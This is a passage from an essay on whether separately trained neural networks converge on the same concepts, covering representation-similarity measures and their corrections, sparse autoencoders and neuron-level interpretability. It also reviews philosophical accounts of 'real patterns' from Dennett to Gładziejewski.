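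The choice of cell size matters less than it seems to. For a fixed amount of gas, changing the cell size adds the same constant to every entropy, so entropy differences and temperature stay the same. The energy, number of molecules and volume don't depend on the cells at all. The detail is lost only if the observer's precision is limited, but errors grow so quickly that almost any realistic limit leads to the same short list of variables.

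Another objection is that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property. In a gas it reflects how fast the molecules move, but light inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and light has no slow or fast particles. This is an advantage for natural latents, because once the oven has reached equilibrium, a thermometer in the air and the colour of the glow give the same reading, so temperature can be recovered from the light as well as the air.

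Observers do affect the list in other ways. An observer who can tell two isotopes of a gas apart will also track the amount of each, while one who can't will treat them as a single substance. The list also depends on the time between observations. The energy in a flask of hot tea barely changes in a minute, but most of the heat is gone by the next day. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions allow for this because the interval between two observations is part of how the data are divided. Two observers who use the same interval should find the same variables.

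The broadest objection is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to a certain scale, that don't merge smoothly. For example, treating light as rays works well for lenses and shadows. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and a closer look reveals fringes that only a wave theory explains. If no single description implies all the others, there may be no single ontology for all minds to converge on. All the minds and networks compared so far learned mostly from the world at a human scale, often through instruments that humans designed.

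The theorem is compatible with a patchwork, because it concerns two agents' predictions about the same parts of the world and doesn't require one ontology for everything. Someone who thinks in rays and someone who thinks in waves agree about where a shadow falls, so a natural latent over that part of the scene, such as the position of the lamp, will translate. Their predictions differ at the bright curve in the cup, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation there. But the hypothesis must be narrower. Agents that observe the world at similar scales and over similar times have good reason to share variables, but the argument from the gas doesn't extend to agents that have never made predictions about the same things.

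## Whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts

Researchers can test whether concepts converge more easily in neural networks than in other agents, because they can train two networks separately and then look inside both. For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare which inputs have similar representations in each network, rather than comparing the lists number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has no particular connection with the fifth number in the other's.

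Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image network placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the fraction of those captions that belong to the ten pictures, so three matches give 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

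The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations tended to match those of the image networks. Image networks that did well on many tasks also matched each other more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and because larger networks can better find the best representation and tend more towards simple ones. But the highest score between text and images was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

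### Agreement by chance

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares each network's whole table of similarities between inputs instead of just the nearest neighbours. CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from overall scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common.

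One reason is width, the number of features in each representation. Suppose two networks each assign d random features to the same n inputs. A feature from one network and a feature from the other will have a squared correlation of about 1/n by chance. There are d² such pairs, so their squared correlations add up to about d²/n. CKA divides this total by a measure of how strongly each network's features vary, which is about d when d is much smaller than n. Random features therefore get a CKA score of about d/n.

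With 1,000 inputs, two networks with 10 random features each score about 0.01, and two with 100 each score about 0.1. For wider networks, the chance score is closer to d/(n + d), where d is the number of features per network and n is the number of inputs, so 1,000 features give about 0.5. With that many random features, each input resembles almost nothing but itself in either network, so the two similarity tables look alike. Features in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance score. The neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours.

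Depth also inflates scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 4 layers each have 16 pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

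Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. They keep the pictures in order and reassign the captions at random, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. They recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the best one.
3. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 percent of the time.
4. They replace the real best score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

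Shuffling destroys any real match between pictures and captions but leaves the networks' width and depth unchanged. The threshold therefore includes both kinds of inflation. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

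The correction may have removed some real convergence too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold depends mainly on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. As models in a family get larger, the threshold can therefore rise faster than the real agreement. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real scores rose faster, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, using the middle or the last one, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. Whether the whole table of similarities converges is therefore still an open question.

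The neighbour trend isn't entirely secure either. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activation values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming for the middle layers of one model family, BLOOMZ, larger models matched the image networks less closely than smaller ones did by both measures.

### Same neighbours, different distances

Two networks can agree on every neighbour and still have quite different categories. Suppose each network places four things along a line:

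| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 40 | 42 |

In both networks, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf and the car's is the lorry. The six distances also have the same order, from dog–wolf, the shortest, to dog–lorry, the longest. But the gap between animals and vehicles is almost twenty times as wide as the gap between the car and the lorry in network B, and only one and a half times as wide in network A. A rule that groups things linked by steps of 3 or less would therefore produce two categories in network B and one in network A.

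*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons did not separate two differences between the neighbour score and CKA. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links the two networks' trees share. In the example, both trees link dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to lorry, so they agree completely.

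For the same 204 pairs of networks, agreement on the trees rose with the models' ability much as agreement on neighbours did, even after the shuffling correction. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks, after adjusting for overall scale. The weight was

exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ),

where τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link keeps 91 percent of its weight at τ = 1, 39 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

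| Strictness | Local agreement left | Global agreement left |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the test became stricter, so it is more informative that the advantage of more capable models also shrank. More capable models are more similar in which things they represent as related, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on how far apart those things are.

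The tree score is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because it mostly repeats the local result. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those that two networks' trees share. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, match more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size.

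The neighbour score also depends on the number of inputs. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a huge one, the image network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

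The agreement between images and text stays roughly constant if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

### A shared world or shared data

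Some agreement remains after these corrections. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, because the networks' data come from the same world. But the agreement could also arise because people choose what to photograph and write about, and because the networks often have similar designs.

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first explanation. They imagine a world made up of separate events, with sensors that give every event its own distinct reading. Some networks learn by giving similar representations to things that occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between readings a and b approaches

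log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

apart from a constant. This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1 percent of all moments, and occur together in 0.5 percent, they coincide 50 times as often as chance would predict. A camera and a microphone that recorded these events would lead to the same similarities.

Real sensors don't meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. The argument also doesn't establish that networks converge on the structure of the world rather than on the results of human selection. The probabilities in the formula are those of the training data, so two networks would converge on whatever patterns their data had in common, including habits of photography and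 description. Huh and colleagues found that when colours are arranged by how often they occur together in images, or in text, the arrangement roughly matches human colour perception. But people produced both the photographs and the text, so the match may reflect human vision.

Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data are enough to explain agreement on broad categories. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this from four language models. Three of them clearly grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one clearly grouped synonyms with very different wording. A network that had mainly learned which words appear together would show this pattern, though the study leaves open whether this explains the result.

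Similar architectures also contribute to the measured similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other before training and 0.612 afterwards. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design and shared inputs. This is a good reason not to treat a high score between two language models as evidence that they have discovered something about reality. Shared design and inputs explain less of the similarity between image and text models, because their inputs differ. Untrained image and text models might still be slightly similar, because pictures with similar colours often have captions with words in common.

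An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the world and the human contribution independently. Researchers could train one network on camera recordings and another on sonar recordings of a simulated world, all made at random times and places. The networks would have different architectures, and no person would select or describe the recordings. If the networks still agreed on neighbours well above the shuffled level, and agreed more as they became better at prediction, shared human data couldn't be the reason. Changing the objects in the simulation should then change both networks' groupings in the same way.

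The reverse experiment would keep the pictures fixed and change how people describe them. One group of writers could caption the pictures using our categories, and another could caption them as if whales were fish. If the language models learned their writers' categories while the image networks stayed the same, the usual agreement between image and language models would depend a lot on how people describe things.

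*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for convergence among networks that learn to predict how actions change an environment. These networks can learn directly from the environment instead of from captions, but people still choose the environments and architectures. Huh and colleagues warn that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make networks converge on human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

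### What a representation is about

Even if an experiment ruled out shared human data, two networks could agree completely and it could still be unclear what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point using an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A horse in poor light can trigger a brain state that usually occurs when a person sees a dog. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

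The same problem applies to networks. If nearly all the wolves in two training sets stand in snow, both networks may group those pictures together. Their agreement doesn't show whether the group is "wolves" or "animals in snow". Shuffling can't help, because the networks really are responding to the same pattern.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a representation does. According to one family of theories, a state is about dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Some of these theories derive functions from evolutionary history, which networks lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that functions can also come from learning. To find out whether a network's state is about wolves or snow, an investigator would then have to ask which of the two the later layers need to succeed at the task the network learned.

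An older technique called model stitching comes closer than similarity scores to testing whether two networks have learned the same concepts. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple connecting layer, and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe a case where the later layers could use the other network's early output, even though one network was trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. However, stitching would work just as well if both networks relied on snow in the picture to recognise wolves.

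### Dividing up a single network

An investigator who wants to list a network's concepts has to divide millions of activations into meaningful parts. As with the network's own division of its data, these parts might already be there or might come from the method.

For several years the main method for finding a network's concepts has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each of the first network's activations from a few of them. Researchers look at what activates each pattern, such as mentions of Paris or faulty computer code. They turned to this method because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several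 concepts.

If sparse autoencoders discover a network's concepts, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders that each learned about 131,000 patterns shared only around 30 percent of them. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others.

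This doesn't prove that the patterns are inventions. If the layer really contained about 440,000 concepts, and each dictionary picked up 131,000 of them at random, the overlap would also be about 30 percent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found some support for this possibility, since larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones had missed. But they also found that many patterns could be broken down into more basic ones. A pattern for Einstein, for instance, could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a dictionary has a separate entry for Einstein seems to depend on its size, much as whether an agent distinguishes breeds of dog depends on how much memory it has.

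The alternative is to go back to studying the neurons, which are already part of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a language model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder patterns. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network where much of this research began, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that if positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 percent of neurons in a language model have one main job.

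Even when each neuron has one main job, it can still take many neurons to describe what the network is doing. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the most active 8 percent or so of one model's neurons at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 other tests of open models. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 family needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons in total, because it has so many more.

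Whether a neuron represents a single concept also depends on whether it is judged by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Judging by outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

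The network, rather than the investigator, sets the boundaries between neurons, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Rotating the neurons' values before that step, as with the two discs and their alternative coordinates, would generally change what the network computes. Neurons therefore have a better claim to be parts of the network than the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary do. But a neuron may not correspond to a concept, and the investigator still decides whether to describe it by its inputs or its outputs.

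Investigators can test their chosen description of a neuron by intervening on it. If a neuron promotes the word "John", switching it off should make "John" less likely and leave most other words alone. Shone and Dunlap ran similar tests, switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

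Researchers can also compare networks by matching individual neurons. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual pattern in a range of separately trained image networks. A matched pair gives researchers a particular candidate for a shared concept to test in both networks, whereas a single score for all their representations, such as a neighbour score of 0.16, can't show which concepts they share.

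## Whether compressible patterns are real

If separately trained networks share a concept that helps all of them predict, the concept may pick out something real. The best-known argument for this inference is in Dennett's 1991 paper on beliefs. People predict each other very well by assuming that others have beliefs and desires, yet nobody has found a belief in the brain the way surgeons find blood vessels. Some philosophers concluded that beliefs must be brain structures anyway, and others that beliefs do not exist. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in a milder sense, as patterns in what people do. To defend this, he asked when any pattern is real.

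### Lost socks and noisy bars

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that can lie where there is no matter, such as in the middle of a ring's hole. Some of his critics thought such points were obviously real, and others thought they were obviously useful fictions. Dennett then defined an equally precise point, his "lost sock centre", as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost.

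Dennett's "lost sock centre" is the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It exists in whatever sense mathematical points exist, but nobody can work out anything interesting from it. An engineer who knows a ship's centre of gravity, by contrast, can work out whether the ship will capsize. Dennett therefore asks which abstract objects are worth taking seriously and sets aside whether they exist in general.

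To make the question precise, he printed six frames of 900 dots each. A program drew alternating black and white bars, ten dots wide, and random noise changed some of the dots. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. A description can instead state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. With an ideal code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong, and about 730 bits if 25 percent are. At 50 percent they take all 900 bits, so stating the rule only makes the description longer.

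Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the bars in his dot images at once because human vision is good at detecting edges. If someone wrote out the same dots as hexadecimal digits, most people would miss the pattern, but it would still be there. By the same reasoning, an encrypted photograph contains a real pattern even if the people looking at it never find the key.

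### Rival accounts of one person

Dennett's two gamblers, Jones with his simple pattern and Brown with his complicated one, can both get rich from the same data. In another of Dennett's examples, each attributes beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and bets on what she will do. They agree on most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

If she does, Brown wins that bet. But Jones may have won just as many others, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. Suppose both do well in the long run, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his account. In that case, Dennett thinks, no further fact settles which account describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which state the same facts in different units. Dennett thinks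 this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ, because switching temperature scales never changes anyone's bets.

A third gambler who knew both accounts could often set better odds than either Jones or Brown. If Jones and Brown are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they are right about 94 percent of the time when they agree. This fits Dennett's claim that both patterns are real, since each contains information that the other lacks.

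He doesn't think every system of patterns is equally good, however. Astrologers also have an elaborate system, but nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life to illustrate several ontologies, each built on the one below. Besides gliders, the game has "eaters", patterns that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair themselves. Someone could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such patterns. A self-reproducing version would need around 10¹³ cells and, if each cell were a millimetre wide, would be about three kilometres across.

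Suppose this computer plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its future by tracking individual cells, by tracking gliders and eaters, or by treating it as a computer running a program. The fastest way would be to ask what a good chess player would do next. Each higher level of description takes far less work but adds some risk of error, because stray debris might break the machine or the program might play badly.

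Dennett's criterion counts bits, however, and what the observer mainly saves here is computing time, as with a single glider.

### To exist is to be a real pattern

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* sums up the account as "to be is to be a real pattern" and offers it as an alternative to Quine's view that we should believe in whatever our best overall scientific theory says there is. Ladyman objects that science has no single overall theory. Engineers can model an iron bar as continuous material, while physicists can model it as a lattice of separate atoms. And if we accepted only the objects of fundamental physics, we would have to give up most of what physicists study.

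Ladyman and Ross accept structural realism, the view that successful theories get the structure of the world right, even if they are wrong about what has that structure. The standard example is Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects, which he worked out in the 1820s. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations.

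Ladyman and Ross go further and deny that there are self-contained individual things underneath the structure. Schwaninger (2019), in *What Simulations Teach Us About Ordinary Objects*, quotes their description of individuals as "only epistemological book-keeping devices". They are motivated partly by quantum mechanics, in which entangled particles don't have fully separate states. Schwaninger thinks cognitive scientists still have to explain why people experience a world of separate tables and chairs.

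The structure in question includes what would happen as well as what does happen. For example, a pendulum would swing more slowly if its string were longer. This partly answers Newman's objection to structural realism, that structure is too easy to find, because an arbitrary ordering of pebbles implies nothing about what would happen in other conditions.

In Ladyman and Ross's definition, a real pattern must support predictions about cases nobody has observed. It must also carry information about something that no physically possible device could work out from a simpler real pattern. They measure simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program for a pattern takes to run. Their definition therefore takes some account of computing time, unlike Dennett's.

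Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life can mislead. It has a bottom level that fixes everything else, and the real world may not have one. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, whereas real things usually show up in several. The last serious doubters accepted atoms after Jean Perrin reported that completely different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given quantity of matter. By this standard, a pattern that compresses several independent kinds of data has a better claim to be real than one that compresses a single kind.

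### Fluids and atoms

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses Dennett's idea to explain how one physical theory's objects relate to another's. His example is a sealed box of fluid. Its contents can be described as about 10²⁴ atoms, with 6 × 10²⁴ numbers needed to specify all their positions and velocities, or as a continuous fluid with a density, pressure and temperature at every point.

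The fluid is hard to equate with all the atoms together, because the atoms are scattered through empty space, while the fluid of the theory has no gaps. Physicists derive the behaviour of fluids from that of atoms without adding the atoms up. In the derivations Wallace finds clearest, they pick out the broadest waves in how the atoms are distributed.

Wallace concludes that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behaviour, and that it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. He calls this principle "Dennett's Criterion". It also covers phonons, the units of sound that physicists use to describe vibrations in a crystal. A phonon is a way the atoms move, so it isn't made of atoms as a wall is made of bricks. More controversially, Wallace uses the principle to argue that the worlds in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics are real patterns in the evolving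 quantum system.

He thinks the criterion doesn't explain how people who use the same theory can disagree about what is real. Suppose two physicists both use fluid dynamics, but only one calls fluids real. They make the same calculations and predictions, so it is unclear what they disagree about.

Wallace answers by treating a theory's mathematics as its main description of the world, and a list of objects as a translation into ordinary language. For example, we can take density as basic and calculate mass from it, or take mass as basic and define density from it. The equations are the same either way, so he thinks physics gives us no reason to call only one translation true. On his view, fluids or atoms exist at a given scale when the most helpful translation at that scale mentions them. He gives beliefs the same status, and argues that anyone who denies that beliefs really exist would have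 to deny that atoms and electrons do too.

### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither prediction nor compression can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of measurements is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists often divide the same data into pattern and noise in several ways. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of more local influences such as tides and currents. Each of these patterns is part of the noise for the others.

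McAllister thinks prediction can't show which patterns are real, because every pattern fits new data with some amount of noise, and any limit on acceptable noise is a convention. He thinks compression can't either, because how much a pattern compresses the data depends on what else the data contain. With suitable noise, a bogus pattern could compress the data more than a real one. He concludes that all patterns are real, because the world produced the whole dataset and so must have produced every component of it.

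This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone makes up a list of heights by tossing coins and subtracts it from the measured sea levels. The measurements equal the sum of that list and the remainder, but the list contains no information about the sea.

Noise also has a limit that isn't set by convention. A random arrangement of black and white dots will match about half the dots in a new frame, so using it to describe the frame saves no bits. Bars that are right 75 percent of the time save about 170 bits per frame, and over enough frames the savings exceed the bits needed to state the rule. Someone who arranges the noise to fit a bogus pattern has put that pattern into the data. McAllister is right that one dataset can contain many real patterns, but Dennett had already accepted this.

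A narrower version of the objection succeeds against Ladyman and Ross, who wanted to exclude patterns that a complete description doesn't need. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez construct a counterexample, using Kolmogorov complexity in place of logical depth. Their dataset consists of three random 200-megabyte strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, in order, followed by an exact copy of that sequence. A₁ is a real pattern because it occurs twice. Q is a 400-megabyte string made by attaching 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to A₁, and it carries as much information about the dataset as A₁ does. Reproducing the whole dataset takes at least 600 megabytes, so no string shorter than Q can do it. Q therefore passes Ladyman and Ross's test despite the added noise.

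Suñé and Martínez's solution is to compare patterns with each other. A pattern Q is dispensable for a dataset D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

Q doesn't help describe D once P is available, and P is simpler than Q. A₁ makes Q dispensable. The full sequence of three strings and its part A₁ are both kept, much as a shirt and its pocket can both be objects.

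If compressibility were enough, anyone could turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. Suñé and Martínez therefore require data from actual research, but they leave open what qualifies. Counting only bits may also exclude gliders, because describing a system in terms of them mainly saves computing time. Suñé and Martínez say that logical depth, which measures computing time, could replace Kolmogorov complexity in their definition. An account meant to include gliders needs some such measure.

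### When two models predict equally well

Dennett made a second set of frames differently, starting with black dots loosely clustered around five vertical lines. A program then repeatedly chose a small window, three dots high, and turned every dot in it the majority colour. The clusters gradually became bars with fairly sharp edges. Someone looking closely can tell these bars from the first set, but Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both as bars. He suspects that beliefs are similar, and that words make them look more sharply defined than anything in the brain.

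This policy makes sense for predicting the dots, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which process made them. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse raises a related difficulty about computation. Suppose one calculator multiplies by adding repeatedly, and another looks up each answer in a table. A model that assumes repeated addition predicts both calculators' answers perfectly, although it is true of only one. Dennett could ask for more data, such as how long each calculation takes. But then he needs to explain how much data is enough to establish what a system contains, and Millhouse finds no such explanation in Dennett's account.

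Millhouse also questions whether simple models are compressed data. His *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data science practice complicates this view and undermines the usual case for real patterns. One difficulty is that a model can be short because it leaves out information. A weather map is far shorter than a list of all the molecules in the air, but nobody could reconstruct the list from the map.

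The features that compress data best may also differ from those that predict best. Millhouse cites two methods of recognising faces. The eigenfaces method keeps the features that vary most between photographs, which helps to reconstruct them, but much of that variation comes from lighting. The Fisherfaces method keeps the features that best distinguish one person from another. A defender of Dennett could call this lossy compression with a distortion function that penalises confusing two people and ignores lighting, but then the purpose of telling people apart helps to determine which patterns count.

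In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse proposes measuring how much work it takes to find a model in a system. An interpretation is a rule that translates the system's physical states into states of the model, and it must be faithful, meaning that the relations between the model's states match those between the system's. Its complexity is the length of the program needed to carry it out. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

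When the first calculator multiplies 4 by 6, one of its memory cells holds 6, 12, 18 and 24 in turn. An interpreter can find the repeated addition just by reading that cell. The second calculator never holds 12 or 18, so an interpreter would have to calculate them. For multiplication, that takes only a few extra lines of code, but reading chess moves off Aaronson's waterfall would take a whole chess program. In Dennett's giant chess computer, by contrast, a fixed key that translates streams of gliders into moves would work for every game.

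The Santa Fe Institute uses a dead salmon as an example of a spurious pattern. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Counting bits shows how such a result can arise. Suppose analysts check 10,000 places in a brain and find one match that noise would produce at a given place only once in 1,000 times. The match is worth about 10 bits of evidence, but specifying its location takes about 13, so the interpretation uses more bits than the pattern saves.

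Millhouse's criterion handles the calculators better than Dennett's does, and it allows patterns to be more or less real. But it starts from a description of the system's physical states, so we cannot use it to judge whether that description is the right one. A short interpretation may also take an impractically long time to run.

### Who is compressing

Dennett says the observer chooses between two real patterns on practical grounds. This can sound as if reality depends on who is looking. Ladyman and Ross tried to avoid this implication by considering every perspective physics allows. On their view, a pattern that only a creature with ultraviolet vision could detect is as real as one that humans see.

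McAllister objects that this relies on current physics to decide which patterns are real, when patterns are supposed to be our evidence for physics. The objection works against anyone who wants a test that presupposes no science, but Ladyman aims to work out what exists given the sciences we have.

The worry also combines the question of why Jones uses a simple pattern with the question of why he wins his bets. His limits and preferences explain only the first. Gładziejewski (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*. People's goals and limits help select among the possible ways of compressing their sensory data, but people cannot choose to find a pattern that the data don't contain. The choice of coding language still matters when compression shortens the data only slightly.

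### Patterns in the senses and patterns in the world

Gładziejewski wants to explain how people acquire their everyday ontology of cats, doors and other objects. He starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its model of what is causing that input. In the version he uses, which is closely connected with Friston's work, the brain minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

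F = Σ Q(M) log [Q(M) / P(M)] − Σ Q(M) log P(D | M).

D is the sensory data, P(M) is the probability of a model M before the data arrive, and Q(M) is the probability the brain assigns to M afterwards. The first sum measures how far the probabilities move. The second, with its minus sign, measures how badly the favoured models predict the data. Gładziejewski compares these to the two parts of a description length. He concludes that a brain working this way extracts real patterns.

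A cat's paws, torso and tail move together, so a model that treats them as parts of one object predicts the input well. Treating the cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard as one object doesn't make the description of the input any shorter. Gładziejewski uses this contrast to answer philosophers who think perception gives us no more reason to believe in cats than in such scattered objects.

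Gładziejewski compares sensory signals to the grid in the Game of Life, and everyday objects to the gliders. This leads him to a conclusion in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to us. Suppose a computer sends a brain in a vat exactly the signals you receive when you open a door. The same model compresses both sets of signals equally well, so compression cannot show whether wood or a data structure causes the signals. Gładziejewski therefore counts the brain's door as no less real than yours.

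Dennett himself places patterns in the world rather than in the observer. He treats beliefs as patterns in people's behaviour and gliders as patterns in the grid. He also accepts that accuracy can explain success. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents that coast accurately. Gładziejewski agrees that something outside us shapes our signals, but he thinks a door's reality consists in how well those signals compress.

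Whether objects are patterns in sensory data or in the world matters when agents have different senses. A person sees a moth and a bat hears its echo, so they have different data to compress. If objects are patterns in that data, we need a further argument to show that the person and the bat have found the same object, whereas if the moth is a pattern in the world, they have detected it in different ways. Ladyman's point about independent kinds of evidence helps here. When sight, touch and a laser all put the edge of a coin in the same place, one coin explains the agreement more briefly than three unrelated patterns do. However, a brain in a vat could get the same result. The agreement is therefore evidence that something beyond the signals has the structure of a coin, but it doesn't show what that thing is made of.

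## Whether ontologies are true or only convenient

Describing a room in terms of coins and tables takes far fewer words than listing patches of colour. Some philosophers take this as evidence that coins and tables exist. Others think that choosing an ontology is like choosing between metres and feet, where one can be more convenient but neither is true.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

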